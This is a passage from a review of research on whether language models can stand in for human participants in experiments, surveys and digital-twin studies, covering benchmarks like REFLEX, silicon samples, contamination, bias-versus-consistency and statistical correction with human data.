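where MSE is the average squared difference between simulated and human effect sizes, and V is what that average would be if the two sets were unrelated. A score of 1 means exact agreement, and 0 means that the simulated sizes are no better than unrelated ones. The best set-up reached 0.292, and a rerun with people would reach 0.972.

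Some simulated effects were too large and others too small. In Knobe's story of the company chairman, 82% of people called a harmful side effect intentional and 23% called a helpful one intentional, while the typical simulation gave 95.7% and 0%. In the campus drinking study, people showed a 1.71-point gap between themselves and their peers, but the gap in the typical simulation was 0.63 points. Dividing every simulated effect by a constant such as 1.43 would therefore improve some estimates and worsen others.

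Compared with giving no instruction, telling the model to act as a human participant noticeably raised agreement on 15 of the 45 hypotheses and lowered it on another 15. Adding age, gender and background raised the average score by 0.034, and adding a full life story left it about the same. Drawing each simulated participant at random from one of the ten models gave a score of 0.522, higher than nine of the ten models achieved alone.

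To test a model on many experiments, researchers used to have to rebuild every study by hand. The tool that Liu and colleagues describe in *Executable Human Study Programs* reconstructs a paper in 10 to 30 minutes, and the 12 social scientists who tried it needed about 20 minutes each to review the result. Four research teams have since used it to convert more than a hundred papers. The tool doesn't measure how well simulated participants match people, but it can catch errors that would spoil such a comparison. In one reviewer's paper, it found that the rating scale in the methods section differed from the one used in the experiment. When it could not read several of the anchor numbers in a scanned 1995 paper on anchoring, it flagged the gap for a person to fill instead of making up numbers, which would have changed the effect that the study measures.

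### Predicting an effect and producing one

A model may be able to predict how people behave without being able to reproduce that behavior. Zheng and colleagues tested these abilities separately on the 30 experiments in REFLEX, their benchmark of mostly group experiments. In the prediction task, a model is given a description of the experiment and predicts whether a change, such as allowing players to punish one another, will raise or lower the outcome. In the simulation task, the same model plays every participant. Each simulated participant sees only what a real one would see, and a program adds up their actions with and without the change.

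The results again use the net directional score, the share of right directions minus the share of wrong ones. The best model, GLM-5.3, ran the 30 experiments with five different samples of participants, which gives 150 simulated effects. Of these, 99 had the human direction, 31 had the opposite direction and 20 were zero:

(99 − 31) / 150 = 0.453

When asked to predict, the same model was right 138 times, wrong 11 times and undecided once, so its score was (138 − 11) / 150 = 0.847. Because the score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, different combinations of answers can give the same score. A model with 68 right directions, 82 zeros and no reversals would also score 0.453, though it would mislead a policymaker far less often.

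| Model | Prediction | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.847 | 0.453 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.800 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.753 | 0.287 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.713 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.707 | 0.260 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.680 | 0.307 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.647 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.533 | 0.140 |

All eight models predicted much better than they simulated, and the 95% confidence interval for each model's gap excludes zero. The models are current, but not the strongest their makers sell.

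To check whether the simulated environments made the human result impossible to reach, Zheng and colleagues had GLM-5.3 write a fixed rule for how participants in each experiment should act. Simple programs following these rules scored 0.853. The model knew how each environment worked and could usually predict the result, so it could write rules that led to it. The score therefore shows only that the right directions were attainable.

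Giving the simulated participants more of the knowledge that the model used when predicting did not clearly improve the score. Adding the model's own prediction to the simulation raised the score only from 0.453 to 0.520, a change that could be due to chance. Adding historical material about related classic studies lowered it slightly, to 0.413.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call a bias cascade, in which small differences in how individuals act grow as participants respond to one another. In their two-player example, each player chooses 0 or 1 at random in the first round, and player 1 repeats that choice in the second. If player 2 has not seen player 1's choice, player 2 also repeats, and the two match half the time. Suppose that when player 2 is shown the choice, people always copy it and simulated participants always do the opposite. Then people match every time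 and simulated participants never match, so showing the choice raises the matching rate by 50 percentage points in people and lowers it by 50 in the simulation. Yet in both groups, with or without the information, every player chooses 1 exactly half the time, so a researcher who compared only individual choices would find perfect agreement.

If this explanation is right, the models should do worse when an effect has to pass through more steps. The researchers sorted the experiments into four levels by the number of steps between the change and the outcome. Averaging their scores for the individual experiments, over all eight models, gives:

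| Level | How the change reaches the outcome | Experiments | Average simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It alters what participants see or earn, and one action settles the outcome | 4 | 0.54 |
| 2 | It works through one response by another participant or by the environment | 9 | 0.34 |
| 3 | Its effects build up over several rounds | 9 | 0.29 |
| 4 | It depends on players anticipating each other, pooling information or passing things on | 8 | 0.08 |

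The decline remained significant after they controlled for other factors. But the level does not fully determine the result. In one level-4 experiment, groups solved problems better with intermittent contact than with constant contact, and all 40 simulations showed an effect in the same direction. The researchers also assigned the levels by hand, and only four experiments were at the first level.

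A level-1 experiment shows that the uniform answers seen in GPT-3.5 still occur in later models. In the human study, a comment that started with one artificial upvote attracted more upvotes. In one simulation, 12 readers in turn saw a comment that started at 0, +1 or −1. All 12 upvoted it every time, so the final scores were 12, 13 and 11, and the starting score did not affect any reader's vote.

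Interaction between simulated participants added a different error in an experiment on how behaviour spreads through a network. Human participants adopted a behaviour more often when their contacts also knew one another. In one simulation, half of the participants who heard about the behaviour adopted it in both the tightly knit network and the random one. But in the tightly knit network, the participants linking one cluster to the next did not adopt it, so only 8 of 14 participants heard about it, compared with all 14 in the random network. Final adoption was 29% in the tightly knit network and 50% in the random one, the reverse of the human result.

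### Recalling a published result

Another possible explanation for the prediction scores is training-data contamination, which means that a model learned from text describing a study, or its results, before researchers tested it on that study. All 30 experiments in REFLEX come from papers published between 1951 and 2018. A model trained on a report that punishment raises contributions to a common fund can repeat this finding when asked to predict, even if it could not have worked it out.

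Remembering a study's result helps a model much less when it simulates one participant in a group. The participants in REFLEX never see the paper's title or the expected result. Even a model that remembers the conclusion has to decide how many points one player should contribute in the third round after seeing what three others did in the second, and published summaries seldom include that detail. The effect then depends on all the players' decisions together. A contaminated model can therefore score well on prediction and poorly on simulation. The eight models showed this pattern, but the gap alone can't prove that contamination caused it.

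Recall can also improve the simulation of an experiment with one participant and one question, because the remembered finding is almost the same as the answer. Llama 3.3 70B's answers in Bose's conformity tests are an example. Replication rates for scenario experiments are therefore more vulnerable to contamination than the simulation scores in REFLEX.

The simplest test of whether a model has already seen a study is to ask it about the study. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 for specific details of several of the articles they examined, and it consistently failed to give accurate ones. They also argue that training data usually leaves out the full text of subscription journals. They conclude that earlier exposure did not bias their results, but the test doesn't support that conclusion. Abstracts are free to read and usually state the main finding. A model may also have learned the direction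 of an effect from lectures, news stories or later papers without being able to recite any details of the original study.

Studies that the model can't have read provide a stronger test. In a 2024 working paper, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 preregistered survey experiments from the United States. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones. The correlation was 0.90 for the unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, so GPT-4 did not need to have read a study to predict its result. But a high correlation does not guarantee the right effect sizes. Survey experiments also question people individually, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 could simulate a group.

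The third approach is to alter a known study. Models did worse on these tests, as with the moral scenarios that Schröder and colleagues reworded. This evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence from unpublished studies because some altered versions are odd. Together, the two kinds of test suggest that models can extend familiar patterns to new studies of a familiar type, but have more trouble when a familiar-looking text means something new.

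### Private tests of web pages

Commercial research is another source of studies that models are unlikely to have read. Designers often run first-click tests, in which people see a picture of a web page or app and click where they would go to complete a task. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, obtained 12 such tests from organisations that had run them on the research platform UXtweak. The tests covered 45 tasks and 3,431 people. All three authors work for UXtweak, whose business would suffer if simulated participants replaced real ones.

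The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same pictures and questions, along with a list of clickable areas, because the models in pilot runs could not locate things on the page accurately. In one version each run simulated one person, while in the baseline version a single reply gave the click counts for the whole sample. They then repeated the baseline with GPT-5.2, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

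| | Different areas clicked per task | Spread of clicks (0 = all on one area, 1 = even) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.0 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1, one person per run | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1, whole sample in one reply | 5.4 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, whole sample in one reply | 6.5 | 0.54 |

When GPT-4.1 simulated one person at a time, nearly every run clicked the same area, whatever personality, age or experience the prompt described. The pattern of clicks differed significantly from people's in 96% of tasks. When it simulated the whole sample at once, this fell to 53%, and its most-clicked area matched people's in 71% of tasks. GPT-5.2 spread its clicks more widely but was not significantly better at putting them in the right places. Its answers to the multiple-choice questions that followed the tasks were also further from people's.

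Kuric and colleagues found that the models favoured elements with labels close to the wording of the task. People also clicked on banners that were not links, misread labels, and went to the contact page when they could not find an answer. Designers run the test to find these mistakes, but the simulated participants mostly did not make them.

The tests had no experimental conditions to compare, so they measure whether a simulation reproduces the spread of behaviour, not an experimental effect. They still show that the "correct answer" effect extends beyond moral and political questions to a practical task, and to a model released more than two years after text-davinci-003.

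### Which experiments replicate best and worst

No single scale covers all of these studies, but several patterns recur:

| Replicates better | Replicates worse |
|---|---|
| Main effects (73–81% in the revised study by Cui and colleagues) | Interactions (46–63%) |
| Original materials used unchanged (80% of main effects with GPT-4) | Materials that needed adapting for the model (69%) |
| Social psychology (Liu and colleagues) | Bargaining, trust and other strategic games, which scored 0.18 lower on average |
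| Markets, reputation and jobs (0.53 in REFLEX) | Networks and collective problem-solving (0.01 in REFLEX) |

Cui and colleagues also found lower replication rates on sensitive subjects such as race and ethics, and suggest that training to avoid controversial answers makes GPT-4 respond more cautiously than people do. The rate may be lower for adapted materials because the changes distort the studies, because studies that need changes are harder for a model to begin with, or both.

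Even an experiment that is suitable in most respects can give poor results with the wrong model. Hoq and Weninger used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some of them with an AI system's credibility label attached. People rated headlines from their own political side about 0.50 points higher than those from the other side, and GPT-5.2 gave a gap of 0.43. GPT-5.2 also came close to reproducing the labels' small effect on people, but it did not reproduce a slight difference in how political groups responded to them. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters, showed no political gap, and the labels explained about 17% of the variation in its ratings not explained by other factors, compared with 0.3% in people.

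REFLEX compared models of more similar ability. By a similar measure, differences between experiments accounted for about 35% of the variation in whether a simulated effect had the right direction, while differences between models accounted for 1.5%. The eight models together got the direction right in 36 of 40 simulations of punishment in a common-fund game, but in only 4 of 40 simulations of whether people contribute more when joining a project is voluntary. A model's overall benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether it can simulate a particular new experiment.

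## Simulated samples compared with surveys and with real individuals

An experiment compares averages between conditions, and a simulation can get that comparison right even if its participants don't resemble any particular people. But a survey measures how many people hold a view, which kinds of people hold it and how divided opinion is, so the simulated participants, as a group, have to resemble the population being surveyed.

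### The first silicon samples

Lisa Argyle's team introduced the idea of the silicon sample in 2023, using the original GPT-3. They started from a weakness of language models. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country, so a model with no further context draws on a skewed mix of voices. But if it has also learned how different kinds of people talk, the researcher can choose the mix. With B for a person's background and V for a vote,

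P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) × P(B)

The model supplies P(V | B), the probability that someone with background B votes a certain way. The researcher takes P(B), the mix of backgrounds, from a representative survey by writing one prompt for each real respondent. This corrects the mix of backgrounds in the simulated sample, but the overall vote estimate is accurate only if the model's P(V | B) is also accurate for each background.

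The backgrounds came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Each prompt was a short first-person life story with up to ten facts, such as race, age, party, church attendance and home state. It ended with words like "In 2016, I voted for", and the team recorded the probability the model assigned to each main candidate's name. The table shows the average probability of a Republican vote.

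| Election | GPT-3 | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

The match looked even stronger for individual respondents. Argyle's team turned each probability into a predicted vote and measured its association with the respondent's actual vote. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the association was 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for the three elections. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 results.

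The prompts included the respondent's party, and most Americans who name a party vote for its candidate, so a rule that predicted votes from party alone would also have scored well. The only group GPT-3 predicted badly was independents who lean to neither party, for whom that rule makes no prediction. GPT-3 also got the trend wrong between 2016 and 2020, when its estimate of the Republican share rose by 4 points while the share among respondents fell by 6.5. The 2020 prompts lacked two of the ten facts, which may explain part of this error.

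Argyle's team called the general property algorithmic fidelity and set four criteria for it:

- Readers can't tell the model's answers from people's.
- Readers can work out the writer's background from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the form, tone and content of the prompt.
- The relationships between ideas, backgrounds and behaviour match those in human data.

They tested the first two on lists of four words describing Republicans or Democrats. Judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists were written by humans. The judges guessed the writer's party correctly 59.5% of the time from human lists and 52.2% of the time from GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance. For the fourth, the team ran the test that Cummins later repeated with 66 other configurations. They gave GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's survey answers and had it supply the twelfth. They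 measured the association between answers with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1. The human and simulated values differed by 0.026 on average.

Simulated samples can meet the criteria and still be inaccurate. For example, a simulated Republican who fits every stereotype easily meets the second one. Cramér's V has no sign, so two answers could be associated in opposite directions in the two data sets and still have the same V. The team set no numerical thresholds but asked for repeated support across many measures and groups. They did not expect a simulated participant to match the individual whose background it was given.

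### Right in total, wrong by group

A silicon sample can match a survey's overall result and still misstate the difference between groups. Suppose a city surveys 500 tenants and 500 homeowners about two proposals, and a researcher simulates the same 1,000 people. Suppose also that each simulated participant gives its group's more common answer, a version of the "correct answer" effect within each group.

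| Support for | Tenants | Homeowners | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rent cap, people | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| A rent cap, simulated | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| More parks, people | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points |
| More parks, simulated | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

On the rent cap, the simulated total is exactly right, although the gap between tenants and homeowners is two and a half times too wide. The error in a total is the average of the errors in the groups, weighted by their size, and here the two cancel:

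0.5 × (+30) + 0.5 × (−30) = 0

For the parks, the same tendency removes the gap between the groups and makes support unanimous. It can therefore exaggerate some group differences and erase others, depending on whether the groups' majorities agree.

One way to judge the group figures is to compare their accuracy with that of the overall human average applied to every group. On the rent cap, the overall figure of 50% would be off by 20 points for both tenants and homeowners, while the simulation is off by 30 for each. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, made this comparison with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology and values. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey average. Someone relying on simulation alone would not have that average, so the test does not show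 whether a simulation is better than no survey. It does measure how well the models represent differences between groups, and on this evidence their assumptions about groups reduced accuracy more than they improved it.

Ratto's models narrowed or widened the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely identified which groups differed most. Their errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions the models erased real differences in access to services, so a planner who simulated a survey to find out who lacks access would miss those differences.

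*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center on 30 September 2026, found that simulated surveys built from digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The tenants and homeowners show both patterns. A model that gives each group its most typical answer would produce both, though other faults could too.

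The Pew Research Center had expected much of this. In an earlier explanation of its methods, it wrote that existing studies, including some of its own, had found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. It also holds that the point of polling is to ask real people, so it was not hoping to replace them.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its tests usefully separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a simulation system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would back for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters constantly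 publish new figures on presidential approval, so a model can reproduce them from its training data. A client who checks a supplier's simulated poll against the president's approval rating is therefore testing it on an unusually easy question.

In Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Verasight put the same questions to 2,000 American adults and a matching simulated sample. Outside researchers chose the questions, which makes it harder to suspect the company of picking ones that models fail. The simulated answers did not reproduce the human pattern on either political or non-political questions.

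Election results provide an independent check on both simulated samples and surveys. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared both kinds of forecast with the results in 14 races. The root mean squared error on the margin between the two parties, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, was 8.3 points for simulated data and 6.4 for same-day polling averages. The polls did better, but 14 races are too few to rule out luck, and an error of 6.4 points is still large.

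### Where silicon samples have done best

In consumer research, companies often show people a short description of a possible product and ask how likely they would be to buy it, usually on a five-point scale. A model asked for a number tends to give the same one repeatedly. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs used with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive to avoid asking for a number. The model instead writes what a customer might say, such as that they would try the product if it were cheaper. Software then compares the meaning of that sentence with a reference statement for each point on the scale and turns the similarities into a spread of ratings.

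PyMC Labs tested this on 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human responses. The simulated ranking of the products reached about 90% of human test–retest reliability, which is how closely people agree with themselves when asked twice. The spread of simulated ratings was also realistic, with a similarity to the human spread above 0.85 on a measure where 1 means identical. If the measure is the usual one, the share of simulated answers at or below any point on the scale differed from the human share by less than 15 percentage points.

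This result matters because the method reproduces the spread of answers as well as the order of the ideas, which the GPT-3.5 studies mostly failed to do, and because a company deciding which five of 57 ideas to develop needs little more than a ranking. But the 57 surveys had only about 163 human answers each, so people's own rankings were noisy, which makes a 90% match easier to reach than it would be against a more precise standard. A good ranking also doesn't show whether young and old customers would buy different things.

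The same review describes a second encouraging case, from the European Social Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. When the prompts did not name the respondent's country, the simulated country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the name raised this to 0.52, so the simulation then reflected some real national differences. However, that correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries, and the result differed a great deal from question to question.

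Evidence across the field is mixed. One review of 25 studies, also cited in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found that simulated samples matched human results well on some outcomes but misrepresented groups or cultures on others. Cummins concludes that a silicon sample's performance on one subject and statistic does not carry over to others. By that standard, the toothpaste result is good evidence only about toothpaste and perhaps shampoo. Marketing researchers who favour silicon samples have mostly proposed them for early work, such as trying out questions before a real survey.

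### One simulation for each person

If a few demographic facts produce stereotypes, much more information about a person might produce a simulation that answers as that individual would. Such a simulation is called a digital twin. Unlike a silicon sample, which copies the make-up of a population, a twin has to match one particular person, and anyone can check its answers by asking that person the same questions.

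Two early tests were promising. In one, researchers simulated more than 1,000 people using transcripts of two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers. The other test produced Twin-2K-500, a public data set of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Its "twins", or simulations of those people, were 72% accurate on answers the researchers had held back, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers.

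Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the second kind of twin a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each twin's prompt contained all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, which is several times more text than text-davinci-003 could accept. The answers covered 14 demographic facts, 279 personality items, 85 tests of cognitive ability, 34 questions on economic preferences, 48 from experiments on biases and 40 on prices. People took about 145 minutes over four sessions to give them.

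The researchers then invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies and gave the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation. The sample was 1,784 people, many of whom took part in several studies. Much of the material was new, so the twins could not simply recall published findings.

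Peng and colleagues scored the twins in two ways. Accuracy is

1 − (average distance between twin and person) / (range of the scale)

so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when its person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The second score is the correlation, across people, between the twins' answers and their owners' answers to the same question. The two can diverge completely. If half of a sample answers 3 and the other half 5, twins that all answer 4 are 83% accurate and carry no information about who answered what.

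To find out what the personal data added, the researchers ran the same studies with less information in the prompt:

| Prompt contains | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers already score 0.629 for accuracy, and a model given no personal information closes most of the gap between that and the twins' score. Giving the twins 500 answers instead of 14 facts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, but it raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, so it helped them tell people apart. That correlation is still very weak. Making the best use of a twin's answer would reduce the typical error in guessing the person's answer by about 2%, compared with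 guessing the average for everyone. Part of even this small correlation may come from the study material rather than from differences between individuals. In some of the studies, different people read different versions of the material, and their twins read the same versions they did, so even a prompt with no personal information could produce answers that correlate with theirs.

The twins' average answers also differed from the people's, by 0.352 human standard deviations across the outcomes, and 105 of the 164 differences were significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. A random sample of n people usually misses the true average by about 1/√n standard deviations, so an error of 0.352 is about what one would expect from asking eight people, or ten by Peng and colleagues' estimate. The study had nearly 1,800 twins, and adding more would not have helped, because they shared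 the same error.

In exploratory analyses, Peng and colleagues identified five distortions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), in a later revision, restates them roughly as follows:

- Insufficient individuation: the answers stay close to those of the model without personal data and vary too little from person to person.
- Stereotyping: the answers resemble those of a twin that knows only demographic facts more than those of the real person.
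- Representation bias: the twins are more accurate for some groups than for others.
- Ideological bias: the answers lean in consistent directions, such as towards kinder views of people and of technology.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins know more and reason better than their owners.

The last of these, which is related to the hyper-accuracy distortion in GPT-3.5, persisted even when the prompt contained the person's own results on 85 cognitive questions.

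The results look so much worse than the 85% of the interview study partly because the interview study calculated its correlations across questions for each person, while Peng's team calculated theirs across people for each question. Nearly everyone would rather have a pay rise than a parking fine. A model that predicts this gets a high correlation across questions for every individual, even with no information about them. For most research on differences between people, the correlation across people is the relevant one. Peng and colleagues also point out that the interview study's data are not public, so outsiders can't see how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

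Richer personal data may still improve simulations, though. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* applies the benchmarks from Peng's team to its own simulations. Those built from detailed self-reports agreed with the participants 70% to 73% of the time, more often than with the model given no personal data. A version built from a persona stereotyped strongly, as Peng's twins had, and matched a simulation given only demographic facts 75% of the time. This suggests that the kind of information matters, and perhaps that 500 questionnaire items describe a person poorly. A direct test would give both kinds of twin the 19 studies that Peng's team has made public.

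Expert judgment is unlikely to settle the matter. When Peng and colleagues asked some experts to predict how the digital twins would perform, the experts were mostly wrong.

### Repeating a result without resembling people

Researchers normally trust a survey result more when a second survey gives the same figure. Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr tested whether that trust is also justified for silicon samples, which are survey responses simulated by language models. Their research centre's blog summarised the results in *Consistently Wrong* (2026). They ran the same survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves, generating 21 simulated data sets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and recruiting three human samples on Prolific. The 24 data sets have 123 variables and 11,648 respondents in total, about 485 each.

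The researchers also compared three ways of producing the respondents. Batch generation produces many respondents from a single prompt. Iterative generation produces them one after another. The two-stage method first creates a varied set of personas and then expands it into a full sample. The consistency score is the pass rate from comparing repeated waves with each other.

| How the respondents were produced | Consistency between waves |
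|---|---|
| Batch | 0.59 |
| Iterative | 0.75 |
| Two-stage | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The weak result for batches is consistent with answers from the same session being correlated. Suppose a researcher requests 500 respondents in ten batches of 50, and answers within a batch have a correlation of 0.1 because the model wrote them together. By the formula for dependent observations, each batch is equivalent to 50/5.9, or about 8.5, independent respondents, and the whole sample to about 85. Its averages would then vary 2.4 times as much from week to week as those of 500 separate people. Batches also gave a more human spread of answers in Kuric and colleagues' web-page tests, because with earlier respondents in its context, the model can make the next one different. The two-stage method may offer both more independent answers and a more human spread, since it creates a varied set of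 respondents before any of them answers.

By the usual standard, the two-stage samples were as reliable as surveys of people, but they resembled people poorly. The average score for alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions, and the better methods improved alignment far less than they improved consistency.

The reason lies in what repetition can detect. The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

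expected squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is how much an estimate changes when the study is repeated, and bias is how far its long-run average is from the truth. Suppose 40% of people would buy a plant-based burger, and three simulated surveys give 61%, 63% and 62%. They agree closely, but all are more than 20 points too high. With a well-drawn human sample, bias is usually small, so agreement between two surveys is decent evidence that both are about right. A language model's bias is the same in every simulated survey, and the results would agree just as closely if the true figure were 10%.

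The human benchmark also has limits, since people who sign up to Prolific are not the general public and three samples of them can share a bias. The low alignment scores show that the simulated samples differ from Prolific's participants, and this is the comparison that matters to a firm thinking of replacing those participants with simulated ones.

Consistency also varied with what was measured. Demographic make-up and broad preferences were much the same each week. The results market researchers usually pay for, such as opinions of particular products, scores built from several questions and relationships between variables, were much less stable.

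## When simulated answers may be used in place of human ones

Repeating a simulated survey does not reveal its bias, so researchers need another reason to trust simulated answers in place of human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches. The first allows a model to replace people in a new study if it has matched them in earlier ones. The second, statistical calibration, keeps some human participants in every study and uses their answers to correct the simulated ones.

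### From past matches to a new study

The argument from a track record needs three premises, though papers seldom state more than the first:

1. In earlier studies, simulated participants gave the same results as people.
2. The new study resembles the earlier ones in everything that made the match possible.
3. The kind of match found, such as the right direction, is good enough for the new study's purpose.

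The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and researchers differ widely in how far they extend it. Hullman and colleagues cite one team that applied it only to variants of the same game, and the developers of Centaur, who say their model can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". A new study may change the people, the treatment or the wording, and any of these changes can make the simulated answers stop matching the human ones.

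An average effect depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a savings app raises saving by 8 points among people under 40 and by 2 points among older people. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average is 5. A simulation that predicts a 5-point increase for everybody matches this exactly, but in a town where four in five people are 40 or older, the true average is 3.2 and the simulated one is still 5.

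Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three foreign-policy experiments that Joshua Kertzer's team had run on people. GPT-4o, given survey-based descriptions of participants, reproduced all three average results, two of which were significant. The researchers then checked 108 cases in which an effect might vary with a trait such as age or ideology. People and the simulation agreed in 91 (84%), all of them cases where neither showed a significant difference. People showed significant differences in six cases and the simulation in eleven others. Chance would produce about six in 108 tests, so there may have been little real variation to find. Either way, the 84% agreement is not evidence that the simulation can predict which people an experiment will affect. Advocates also propose simulating political elites, small minorities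 and people of the past, for whom little or no human data exists to check the result.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious problem with simulating responses to a new treatment. In a real experiment, participants' backgrounds and habits are already set when the treatment begins. A language model infers a simulated person's unstated traits from the whole prompt, including the treatment. In the paper's example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical terms, or someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms.

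In symbols, the simulated average under treatment a, for a described persona L, is

Σ_x E(Y | a, x, L) × P(x | a, L)

where x runs over the kinds of person who fit the description. In a randomised experiment the last factor is P(x | L), the same in both conditions. Suppose athletes rate any coach 4 out of 7 and other men rate any coach 6, so that the coaches are equally good. If the model plays an athlete 70% of the time with the technical coach and 20% with the other, the averages are 4.6 and 5.6. The simulation reports a one-point advantage that doesn't exist, and more runs would only make it look more certain.

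Lin and colleagues propose asking simulated participants about things the treatment can't change, such as their race or citizenship. If the answers differ between conditions by more than chance would explain, the model is simulating different people in each condition. They tested this in opinion surveys that opened with a leading statement and in conversations with an AI agent that praised or disparaged a book or film, and found such differences in most models. Adding details to the persona often reduced the differences. In the surveys, though, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased them for several models, while adding answers to questions about the topic itself reduced them. The estimated treatment effects changed with the first additions and then settled, but they may still be wrong about people, since the study did not compare them with human effects.

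Simulated participants produced different results from people in two direct comparisons. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether a language model could make news more acceptable to readers from the other party. It paired each of its 176 Republican participants with a simulated one who had the same age, gender, race, trust in the media and familiarity with each headline. The simulation, run on OpenAI's o3-mini, overestimated how well the treatment worked. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o's answers lacked biases that people showed and contained others that people didn't, so the simulation and the human experiment led to different findings.

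The third thing that may change is the wording. Schröder and colleagues altered moral scenarios and found that a correlation of 0.97 can fall sharply after a few edits. A truly new study usually changes all three at once.

### What would make the inference sound

Hullman and colleagues take two conditions from work by Jens Ludwig's team. The first is that the model's training data contains no study from the relevant family, old or new. If it contains the old studies but not the new one, the model's accuracy on the old ones overstates how well it will predict the new one. The developers of the strongest models don't publish their training data, so a researcher would have to use a model with open data or study only material written after the model's cut-off date.

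The second condition is that the model's errors do not distort the quantity the study measures. Suppose supporters of two parties both donate $20 on average, and the model predicts $22 for one party and $18 for the other. Its overall average is right and its typical error is small, but its predictions show a $4 gap between the parties that does not exist. In a test by Naoki Egami's team, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Checking this condition requires human answers from the new study. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who was already sure the condition held would not need the simulation.

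The argument for using simulated answers in place of human ones can be sound when a researcher can list every study in a family. Benjamin Manning and John Horton defined a set of scenarios, drew some at random and collected human answers to those. They chose the prompts on one part of the sample and measured accuracy on the rest, which gives an estimate of accuracy, with a margin of error, for the whole list. The estimate holds even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, but it doesn't cover any outside the list.

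### Correcting simulated answers with a few human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that works with any model, however biased. It needs a large simulated sample and a small paired sample, in which each real person has a simulated counterpart with the same background and the same questions. For an average, the corrected estimate is

θ = (1/N) Σ_j f(X̃_j) + (1/n) Σ_i (Y_i − f(X_i))

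The first term is the mean of the N simulated answers. The second is the average difference, human minus simulated, over the n pairs.

Take a yes-or-no question, with yes counted as 1. The 10,000 simulated answers average 0.62. The 200 real people average 0.50, and their simulated counterparts average 0.60. The corrected estimate is

0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.52

The same sum can be written 0.50 + (0.62 − 0.60). The model's general lean towards yes cancels out, so the large sample only adds 0.02 to the estimate. It adds this because the model predicts that these 200 people are slightly less inclined to say yes than the population they came from.

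Whether the adjustment helps depends on the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth:

SE = √( σ²_d / n + σ²_f / N )

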